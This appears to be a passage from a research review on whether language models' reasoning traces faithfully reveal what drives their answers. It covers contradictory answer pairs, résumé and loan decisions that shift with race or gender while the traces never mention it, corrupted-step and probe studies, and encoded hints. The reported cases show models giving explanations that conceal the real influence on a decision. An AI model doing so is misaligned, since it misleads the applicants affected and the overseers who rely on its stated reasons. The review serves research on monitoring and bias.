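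3. The model did worse on the question where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

The first condition requires at least 15 of the 20 answers to be the same. A model that chose every answer by coin toss would meet it about 4% of the time, or on roughly 200 of the pairs. The other two conditions remove many of these chance results. As a further check, the researchers collected 100 answers instead of 20 from eight models with low rates. On average, 76% of the pairs passed this test, which a model answering by coin toss would almost never pass.

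| Model | Pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

In one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's pairs, about the novels *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*, typical traces gave these page counts:

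| Question | *The Great Hunt* | *House of Leaves* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *The Great Hunt* longer? | about 800 pages | about 700 pages | Yes |
| Is *House of Leaves* longer? | about 600 pages | about 700 pages | Yes |

The model gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of its ten answers to the first question, and around 600 in all ten answers to the second. Either trace looks fine by itself, because the answer follows from the page counts. The answer may well depend on the trace, since changing the 800 to 600 would probably change the answer to no. But the trace omits whatever led the model to give a higher page count when that would justify a yes.

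This needn't be post-hoc rationalization. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might change which facts the model recalls, which might then determine the answer. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because of a result from Llama 3.3 70B. They could predict about two thirds of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards yes on different kinds of question, using only its internal activity before it started reasoning. This is evidence that the lean comes before the trace, but not that it causes the answers.

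Models also sometimes changed their argument without changing the facts, which a difference in recall can't explain. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and correctly said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and said no again.

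The evidence is much weaker for the strongest models. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 2% of the pairs that had passed the filters were still ambiguous, which is more than the total rate of biased pairs for several models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers about the area of the city of Mérida, which different sources list as 27 and 59 square kilometres. In a stricter test on locations, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no biased pairs, while 9% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were still biased.

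Claude's rate of 0.04% is also partly due to its willingness to decline to answer. With the smaller thinking budget, it failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With the larger budget, that fell to 6.5%, and Claude sometimes invented a reason to answer.

### Hiring decisions that change with a name

Two different decisions about a job applicant can both look reasonable, whereas contradictory answers about page counts reveal a mistake. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models the same résumés under names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. This worked in a simple test, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's description of its company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%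 of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender. For most of the models this is weak evidence, because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much more, so Karvonen and Marks examined its reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. They again found no mention of either.

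In one case, Claude recommended interviewing Tamika Williams but not Todd Baker, whose résumé was identical except for the name. It credited both with about 20 years of IT experience, leadership and an engineering degree, and it noted that both résumés could look more polished. But it recommended Williams "despite some format issues" and counted Baker's "outdated resume format" against him. As with the chair suppliers, the trace included the relevant facts but not what made Claude weigh them differently.

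Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but that wouldn't explain why Claude's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates.

The instruction not to discriminate makes it harder to interpret the absence of race from the models' reasoning. Citing a candidate's race as a reason would show that a model had broken the instruction, so the omission fits the prediction that models register forbidden causes without reporting them. The omission would also fit a model that had never registered the candidate's race.

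Karvonen and Marks have separate evidence from four open-weight models. They identified the patterns of internal activity that distinguished text about Black people from text about White people, and text about men from text about women. When they held these patterns at a neutral midpoint, the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. So these models represented race and gender internally, and this information contributed to their decisions. The researchers couldn't run the same test on Claude, and a model can represent a candidate's race without representing how race affects its decision.

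Karvonen and Marks use a version of the popular view to explain why the reasoning traces don't mention these biases. They say résumé screening decisions are easy to justify afterwards, which may not be true of decisions in demanding tasks. But their experiments didn't include a demanding task for comparison.

Reasoning does not reliably remove the bias either. Asking three leading models to reason eliminated the racial gap that Meta's description had produced, but the gap returned when the models were instructed to be highly selective. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) changed the sex or race in records given to three reasoning models. Thinking removed some differences between the paired decisions and created others, because it made the model more confident in whichever answer it was already leaning towards.

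Reasoning can also be biased without containing a biased statement. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers labelled 257 traces from tests of gender bias and found that explicit statements of bias were only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers.

A model's stated reasons can change even when its decision does not. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on real mortgage applications, changing whether the property was in a mostly White or a minority neighbourhood. When a model rejected both versions, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority neighbourhood. This happened even in a model whose decisions barely differed between neighbourhoods. Instructions against bias increased the disparity in a vague category called "Other", which applicants would find hard to contest. These reasons are part of the model's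 output rather than its trace, but an applicant who saw only one rejection could not notice the pattern.

### An automatic search for unmentioned biases

Karvonen and Marks knew that they wanted to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
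2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
5. A further model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a factor. If it does so in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions, the search discards the attribute.

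The fourth step separates bias from chance. Suppose the decision differs in 100 of 1,000 pairs. If the attribute has no effect, each version should be approved in about 50 of those 100. If one version is approved in 67 and the other in 33, the attribute raises the approval rate by 34 in 1,000, or 3.4 percentage points. The test requires stronger evidence when more attributes are tested.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found 52 unmentioned biases, with effects ranging from 1.5 to 6 points and averaging 3.4. Many are the same bias in different forms. For instance, one test of gender in hiring changed the pronouns and another changed the first name. As in the earlier hiring study, the gender biases all favoured women and the racial and ethnic ones all favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected,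 but they have no direct evidence for this.

The largest effect in the loan task was in Claude Sonnet 4. One application came from Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income suspicious for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 such pairs, the approval rate was six percentage points higher for minority applicants, and Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where its decision changed.

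That 1.7% isn't corrected for decisions that changed by chance, but correcting it would make little difference. Even if ethnicity was responsible for only a third of the changed decisions, and every mention of it came from that third, Claude would have disclosed its influence in about 5% of those cases.

The method depends on edits that change only one thing, but some changed more. In a test of formal language, the casual applicant wanted a loan to take a nice vacation and relax, while the formal applicant wanted one so that the family could recharge and make memories together. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but it may have been responding to the mention of the family. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested attributes because the edits changed too much else, though they accept that some flawed ones will have got through.

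The researchers also tested whether the search could find biases they had planted. They told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either be open about it or keep it secret. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, identified the direction of each one correctly, and correctly discarded all 40 open ones.

The models' reasoning did cite many influential attributes, including some with much larger effects. Moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the reasoning always discussed the location. Whether the reasoning cited an applicant's command of English depended on the task. In hiring, it changed one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. In lending, it changed three models' approval rates by two to five points, and their reasoning almost never mentioned it.

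Hiring and lending decisions are both judgment tasks, so the kind of task can't explain the contrast. One possible explanation is that good English is a respectable reason to hire someone but a strange reason to lend them money. Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to report the first reason and miss the second. Another possible explanation is that larger effects are easier to notice.

The search may undercount omissions, because it counts an attribute as mentioned even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up applicants' demographics, and in the loan task it sometimes called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the applicant's race did affect the decision, that statement is false, but the search would still count it as disclosure. Grok had three unmentioned biases, the fewest of the seven models, partly because it brought up demographics so often.

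Training a model to reason did not clearly reduce the number of unmentioned biases. In the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had three, as did Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base model. Reasoning models have disclosed planted hints more often than ordinary models in some experiments, but a hint is an explicit remark that a model can easily mention. Three biases per model are too few to establish that this advantage disappears for influences that were not planted.

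### Describing a stereotype and relying on it

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examined what models say about a bias after they learn of their mistake. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, handwrote answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The youngest wrote formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, while the oldest wrote about wanting season tickets to ice hockey. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its author's age and gender. After many of these sessions, Lee told the model the correct matches and asked it to explain its choices.

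| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 attempts, apparently because it took formal writing as a sign of age. It was the model most influenced by this bias and also the one that described it best. It was by far the most likely to discuss stereotypes afterwards, and in the passages Lee read, it was criticising its own reasoning.

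GPT-4o was almost exactly as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes, so the results don't show that better descriptions go with worse judgments. Claude Fable 5 had few mistakes to explain. Lee counted words beginning with "stereotyp", which can't distinguish a real diagnosis from a passing use of the word, and the study used only three texts.

The models also gave their explanations after learning the right answers. Anyone who knew that a teenager had written the formal answer could guess that a stereotype had caused the error, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard a correct explanation is not evidence of introspection.

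In another part of the experiment, Lee tested whether a warning in advance would help by telling the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4 scored 18%, no better than before, although it could produce much the same criticism after the fact.

### Whether low rates mean the problem is fading

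The rates of contradictory answers give some grounds for optimism. The best version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on only two of 4,834 pairs (0.04%), while GPT-4o-mini's rate was more than 300 times as high. If stronger models keep improving, the problem might largely disappear.

But newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had four times the rate of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Knowing more facts also helps a model answer questions about books and rivers, but it may not help it choose between job applicants. In the automatic search, GPT-4.1 had 12 unmentioned biases and Claude Sonnet 4 had ten, compared with seven for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. These counts are rough because they include different versions of the same bias, but they don't suggest that stronger models are free of unmentioned biases. The models in that study date from 2025,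 so current ones may differ.

A small bias can still affect many people. If a lender used a model with a three-percentage-point bias to assess 100,000 applications, changing the attribute in all of them would change the number of approvals by about 3,000. A bias keeps affecting the same group, and lenders that use the same model will share it. Random errors of the same size would affect applicants from every group, and someone rejected by one lender because of such an error might be approved by the next.

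The effects are small compared with some human discrimination. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues cite a field experiment in which employers responded to résumés with White-sounding names about 50% more often than to the same résumés with Black-sounding ones. The difference matters when choosing between a model and a human recruiter, but it doesn't make the model's trace any better at revealing the remaining bias.

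Nobody could have found these biases by reading one trace at a time. Claude's doubts about a janitor who earned $156,564 were sensible, and only the second application showed that it didn't raise them about every applicant. Even the automatic search tests only the attributes that a model suggests after reading 30 applications. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the search found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice.

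## Whether answers depend more on the trace when a task is harder

The first half of the popular view is that a demanding task forces a model to rely on its written reasoning. Researchers have found good support for this in long calculations. The evidence from other tasks is more mixed, partly because the tests measure different things.

### Three ways to test dependence

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model about a fictional people, 30% of whom own a TV. 24% of those owners have at least four. To find the share of the whole population with at least four TVs, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2% from the options.

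One test, early answering, checks how much of the trace the model needed:

1. Save the full trace and the answer.
2. Cut the trace after a given sentence, or remove it entirely.
3. Make the model answer immediately.
4. Compare the new answer with the original, then repeat for every other cut.

If the model already answers 7.2% with no trace, it didn't need one for this question. Step corruption checks something else, namely whether the model follows what it has written:

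1. Replace one step of the trace with a wrong one.
2. Delete everything after it.
3. Let the model continue from there and answer.

When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

An activation probe leaves the trace alone and looks inside the model. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small program that learns to predict something from them:

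1. Record the activations while the model writes traces for many questions.
2. Train the probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to some point.
3. Apply it to new questions and see how early it gets the answer right.

Different tests can give different results on the same task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers. Replacing it with a trace supporting the opposite answer changed more than half of them in every model. So the models rarely needed a trace to answer these questions, but a misleading trace often changed their answers.

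Early answering also works only if the model answers early. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer. On grade-school mathematics, the models wrote long answers anyway 43% of the time, and most of those contained reasoning. They did this more on harder questions, so a researcher who merely asks for a direct answer will underestimate dependence on the trace most where the task is hardest. Researchers can prevent this by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it a few words later. With that method, written reasoning raised the accuracy of one leading model, Qwen4-Max, by 16.0 percentage points on competition mathematics, compared with an apparent gain of 2.7 points when the researchers only asked for a direct answer.

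### Multiple-choice tests and long sums

Lanham and colleagues tried early answering and step corruption on a 175-billion-parameter model. The change scores below are averages over all the places where they cut the trace or added a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a score of 1 means it always did.

| Test | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Change score, trace cut | Change score, mistake added |
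|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The answers changed most on the tests where the model did worst without a trace. But those tests consist of algebra and logic problems, so the cause could be their difficulty or the kind of task. Lanham and colleagues considered both explanations. A trace can also change answers without improving them, as happened on LogiQA.

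The AQuA result counts somewhat against the seventh prediction, that tasks beyond a model's ability produce a guess with a justification. The model got most AQuA questions wrong even with a trace, yet its answers responded to changes in the trace more than on any other test. But an unsure model may also change its answer by chance. After adding each mistake, the researchers had the model continue the trace with some randomness, and compared the new answer with the original one rather than with the answer from a new continuation of the intact trace.

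Lanham and colleagues varied difficulty within one kind of task by having models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Models gave the same answer with and without a trace more often when there were fewer numbers to add, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones on the same sums. These results fit the prediction that a model has to write down its steps once a serial task is too long to do at once. Because the harder sums were also the longer ones, the results don't show whether difficulty affects reliance on the trace in tasks that need few steps.

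Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, questioned the measure used to compare model sizes, which was how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Some weak models scored high on it because they favoured one letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the score by how often a model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled. The corrected score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74).

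How often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace inevitably depends partly on its accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time in both conditions must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions, while one that is right 40% of the time could do so far less often. Bentham and colleagues rightly object that a model's traces don't become unfaithful just because the model is accurate. The score can still indicate whether a model needs a trace, since a model that can answer correctly without one doesn't need it. But it can't establish whether the model used the trace it wrote, just as a person who can add numbers in their head may still rely on paper.

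Stronger models do not always need their traces less. Ariel and colleagues compared written reasoning with forced direct answers, and found that writing helped the larger models more in all eight model series on BIG-Bench Hard and in four of the eight on competition mathematics. A very weak model may fail with or without a trace. A model should need its trace most on problems that it can solve with written reasoning but not by answering directly.

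### When models follow a corrupted step

Renee Jia and Di Mu applied step corruption on a larger scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, and corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In their example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the corruption changes the 3 to a 7. The model could ignore the error and carry on with 8 apples, point out the error and correct it, or continue with 12 and get the answer wrong.

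| Benchmark | Accuracy before any corruption | Wrong after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These figures come from 21,238 continuations, but they don't compare like with like. On GSM8K the researchers had changed numbers and operations, while on the other benchmarks they had inserted false statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They therefore ran the missing combinations, using the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task:

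| Type of corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

A changed number was about 16 times as likely to produce a wrong answer in the harder arithmetic as in the easier arithmetic. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to all their data, and attribute 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of corruption. The split is less clear than these figures suggest, because their measure of difficulty is a ranking of the benchmarks, so it also includes the effect of every other difference between them, such as the kind of task. In multistep arithmetic, the type of corruption made a difference of 46 percentage points.

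The comparison between MMLU subjects is better, because they share a format and types of corruption. The model was wrong after 7.5% of corruptions in high-school psychology, where its normal accuracy was 93%, and after 52.2% in college mathematics, where its normal accuracy was 36%. Mathematics involves more calculation than psychology, but the highest error rate (53.7%, from only 54 continuations) was in global facts, which mainly tests recall.

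The result for BIG-Bench Hard is less certain. Two annotators checked 35 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and found that 14 were right. The program had usually mistaken a stray "A" in the text for the model's choice. If that share holds across the benchmark, the rate falls from 40.9% to about 25%, close to MMLU's. An earlier check of 37 answers by one annotator would put it at about 15%, below MMLU's. In a small random sample, BIG-Bench Hard still had the higher rate, 24% against 15%, but those rates came from only six and four wrong answers. The multistep arithmetic result doesn't have this problem, because its answers are whole numbers.

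### What recoveries and failures can show

On easy tasks, the model usually reaches the right answer despite the error, so Jia and Mu describe the trace as decorative. But the model can correct the error and still depend on the trace. It can reread in the question that the person bought 3 apples, write the correct total and use that total for the rest of the problem. In the whiteboard analogy, someone notices a wrong number, writes the right one below it and keeps working from the board.

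The results from Ariel and colleagues make it hard to argue that the trace is merely decorative on GSM8K. Among the third of their models that gained most from written reasoning, it raised accuracy by an average of 69 percentage points on GSM8K and 26 on BIG-Bench Hard. These averages exclude the models that gained less, but the order of the two benchmarks is the reverse of Jia and Mu's. Models can rely heavily on written steps for grade-school problems and still be good at repairing those steps.

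It is unclear how often the model noticed the error. Jia and Mu used another model to sort the recoveries into silent ones and explicit corrections, and the share counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave that model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It reports that large reasoning models often answer correctly after an injected error. In one version of its experiments, the trace ends immediately after the error, so a model that recovers has done so without writing a correction.

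Failures are ambiguous too, because models fail more often on harder tasks anyway. Jia and Mu compared each result with the original correct answer and report no control in which they left the step intact. A better control than a plain rerun would reword the step without changing its meaning and then let the model continue. A plain rerun would have produced the same trace, because they always had the model choose the most likely token.

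Lucky guesses alone could make weaker models look more dependent on their traces. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses. Llama-3.1-8B, which Jia and Mu also tested, scored 40.8% on MMLU. It would then have known 21% of the answers and guessed another 20% correctly, so nearly half of its correct answers would have been lucky. If any disturbance made it guess again, it would get three quarters of the lucky ones wrong. That is about 36% of the test cases, even if the model took nothing from the corrupted step. The same calculation gives 8% for Gemma. The rates Jia and Mu observed were higher, at 62.8% for Llama and 22.3% for Gemma.

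Rewording a trace may also do some harm. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own traces with paraphrases, random characters and false facts, and found that a change of style can make it harder for a model to recover.

Jia and Mu's arithmetic results partly make up for the missing control. In multistep arithmetic, a changed number caused 46 percentage points more wrong answers than a false statement did, so most of its effect must come from the number rather than from disturbing the trace. Even adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time. On GSM8K, changed numbers caused no more wrong answers than false statements. This contrast is the study's best evidence that models follow their written steps more closely in harder calculations.

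Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a model follows an error, as a reasoning-trained model shows:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

These tasks were hard for the DeepSeek model, whose accuracy was between 20% and 52%, yet it rarely followed the corrupted step. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training led it to check its work routinely. But they corrupted steps in the answer the model writes after its reasoning trace, not in the trace. A simpler explanation may be that the model took the right result from the finished trace, if that was still in its context.

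All three models are small, with nine billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers corrupted only one step at a time. The share of wrong answers fell from 33.5% when the error came a quarter of the way through the trace to 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through, partly because late errors have fewer steps left to affect. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much corrupting a step lowers a model's confidence in its answer. Corrupting steps beyond about 70–85% of the way through either barely changed confidence or raised it. An answer can therefore depend much more on some parts of a trace than on others.

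### How early the answer can be read

Researchers can use probes on large models without disturbing the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict the final answer from unfinished traces in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having a second model read the text and identify which option, if any, the first model was leaning towards.

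On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the reader could identify the answer from the trace. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the methods' accuracy rose as the trace got longer. A gap near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became available inside the model.

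| Gap between the reader and | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| the probe, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| forced answers, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| the probe, GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| forced answers, GPT-OSS | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The gap almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder questions, but only about halved for GPT-OSS.

A probe could in principle work out the answers itself, so the researchers trained an identical one on random labels. It scored 28%, close to guessing, compared with 88% for the real probe. The real probe might also have worked less well on GPQA-Diamond because it was trained on MMLU. That can't be the main reason for the difference between the two benchmarks, because the forced answers show the same difference and don't involve a probe.

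Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The model could still have been checking its answer in those traces, because a probe can't distinguish a check that finds no error from text with no purpose. In other traces, checking did find an error. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

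A more practical test is to stop DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and use the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Even on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, it saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, though with a lower confidence threshold.

MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in kind as well as difficulty, since MMLU questions mostly require recall and GPQA questions take several steps. Boppana and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions, which varied the difficulty for the model without changing the questions. In the full DeepSeek-R1, the probe could read the answer early in the trace. In the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second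 half. However, the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results to one another, and the smaller versions differed from the full model in training as well as size.

Cox and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of task matters even when difficulty is similar. They applied a probe just before the trace began and measured how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where guessing would score 0.5. Across their five models, the probe scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and on whether social behaviour was acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 on whether statements about sport were plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

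Logical deduction wasn't always the hardest of these tasks. Without a trace, Qwen 2.5 3B got 69.8% of the sports questions and 72.4% of the logic questions right, yet the probe scored 0.90 on sport and 0.69 on logic. A model may be able to judge a sentence about football immediately, as it might grade an essay, whereas it has to work out a deduction.

The trace can still affect an answer that a probe can predict early. On the sports questions, the probe scored 0.96 for Gemma 2 9B, but replacing the trace with dots changed 52% of the answers that Cox and colleagues tested. They also pushed the models' activations towards "yes" or "no", which often flipped the answer. In the larger models, these pushes worked far more reliably than random pushes of the same size. One model then supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Because the pushes continued throughout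 the trace, they show that this internal pattern influences the answer, but not that the answer was settled before the model began to write.

### Being unsure and being wrong

A question can be hard because the model doesn't know what to answer or because it is confident in a wrong answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) examined how three small models divided their probability between the options before writing anything. A model had a strong prior belief if it put nearly all the probability on one option, and a weak one if it spread the probability evenly. Strong beliefs usually stayed the same after the trace, whether they were right or wrong.

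Wan and colleagues then gave one model a trace that another model had written to support a different option. The table shows how often the first model accepted the trace's conclusion.

| Model and questions | Strong belief | Middling belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, commonsense | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo2-7B, social situations | 42% | 43% | 57% |
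| Mistral-7B, social situations | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The questions within each row are of the same kind, so the differences come from how sure the model was. This is better evidence than a comparison of benchmarks, and it suggests that uncertainty predicts dependence better than difficulty does. A question that a model gets confidently wrong is hard for it by any ordinary measure, yet a trace is least likely to change its answer to such a question. Strong beliefs still changed in 38% to 51% of cases, so the trace mattered even then. A model may treat another model's reasoning differently from its own.

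*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after their traces on the same set of questions, which tested commonsense reasoning, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed 25% of their answers, and models with full reasoning training changed 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, changed 65%. Their confidence before the trace was also much lower, which fits the findings on prior beliefs. But these models have learned to reason before they answer, so forcing an early answer may understate their knowledge.

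Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. In instruction-tuned models it stayed almost flat on most tasks but changed more on the science questions, as one would expect if models depend more on the trace when questions are harder. In distilled models it often jumped near the last step. The researchers take the jump as a sign that the model needed the whole trace, but it could equally occur because the last step states the answer, which would raise that answer's probability in any model. When they planted hints, traces from distilled models often steered the answer towards the hint without mentioning it.

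### Difficulty or the kind of task

Only some of these comparisons vary difficulty while keeping the kind of task the same:

| Comparison | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of 2 to 16 numbers (Lanham and colleagues) | Difficulty and length | Models needed the trace more for longer sums |
| GSM8K and multistep arithmetic (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) | Mainly difficulty | Models followed changed numbers far more in the harder arithmetic |
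| Small and large models on MMLU (Boppana and colleagues) | Difficulty for the model, and training | The answer was readable later in the smallest model |
| Strong and weak beliefs (Wan and colleagues) | How sure the model was | Unsure models followed a contrary trace more often |
| Sports and logic questions (Cox and colleagues) | Mainly the kind of task | The answer was less readable in advance for logic |
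| MMLU and GPQA-Diamond (Boppana and colleagues) | Both | The answer was readable later on GPQA-Diamond |
| MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) | Both | Models followed errors more on BIG-Bench Hard, if the scoring is right |

The first half of the popular claim holds up well for serial tasks, where answers depend more on the trace when a calculation is too long for the model to do at once. Models are getting better at answering without written reasoning, so the calculations they can do at once are getting longer.

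For judgment tasks, a better rule is that answers depend more on the trace when the model is unsure. Making a judgment harder will increase dependence only if it also makes the model less certain. None of the studies had models grade essays or choose between job applicants, so the studies provide little evidence about the hard judgments that matter most in practice. BIG-Bench Hard does include some judgment tasks. After a corrupted step, Gemma was wrong in 26.8% of cases when recommending films and 72.3% when judging what caused an event, but the answers to these tasks are words or option letters, which the scoring program sometimes misread.

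## Whether harder tasks make models disclose what influenced them

Evidence that models rely on their traces in long calculations doesn't establish the second half of the popular view, that a demanding task forces a model to disclose what influenced its answer. An answer can depend on a trace that never mentions the deciding factor. A task can also be demanding either because the question is hard to answer or because the influence is hard to use. If the prompt includes a professor's remark that the answer is B, the model can use it without any work, even when the question is about quantum chemistry.

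### Hints that need decoding

A simple hint states an answer. A complex hint gives a rule from which the model has to calculate one. In an example from Dhoot, the prompt numbers the letters of the alphabet from A = 0 and adds that the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. Following the hint takes four steps:

1. Convert the letters to numbers: X = 23 and D = 3.
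2. Add them: 23 + 3 = 26.
3. Divide by 4 and keep the remainder: 26 = 6 × 4 + 2, so the remainder is 2.
4. Convert the remainder back to a letter: 2 = C.

Dhoot and colleagues compared simple and complex hints on eleven models, repeating an experiment that a 2025 study had run only on Gemini models. Each model got 60 GPQA science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a metadata tag, and the complex hint encoded one.

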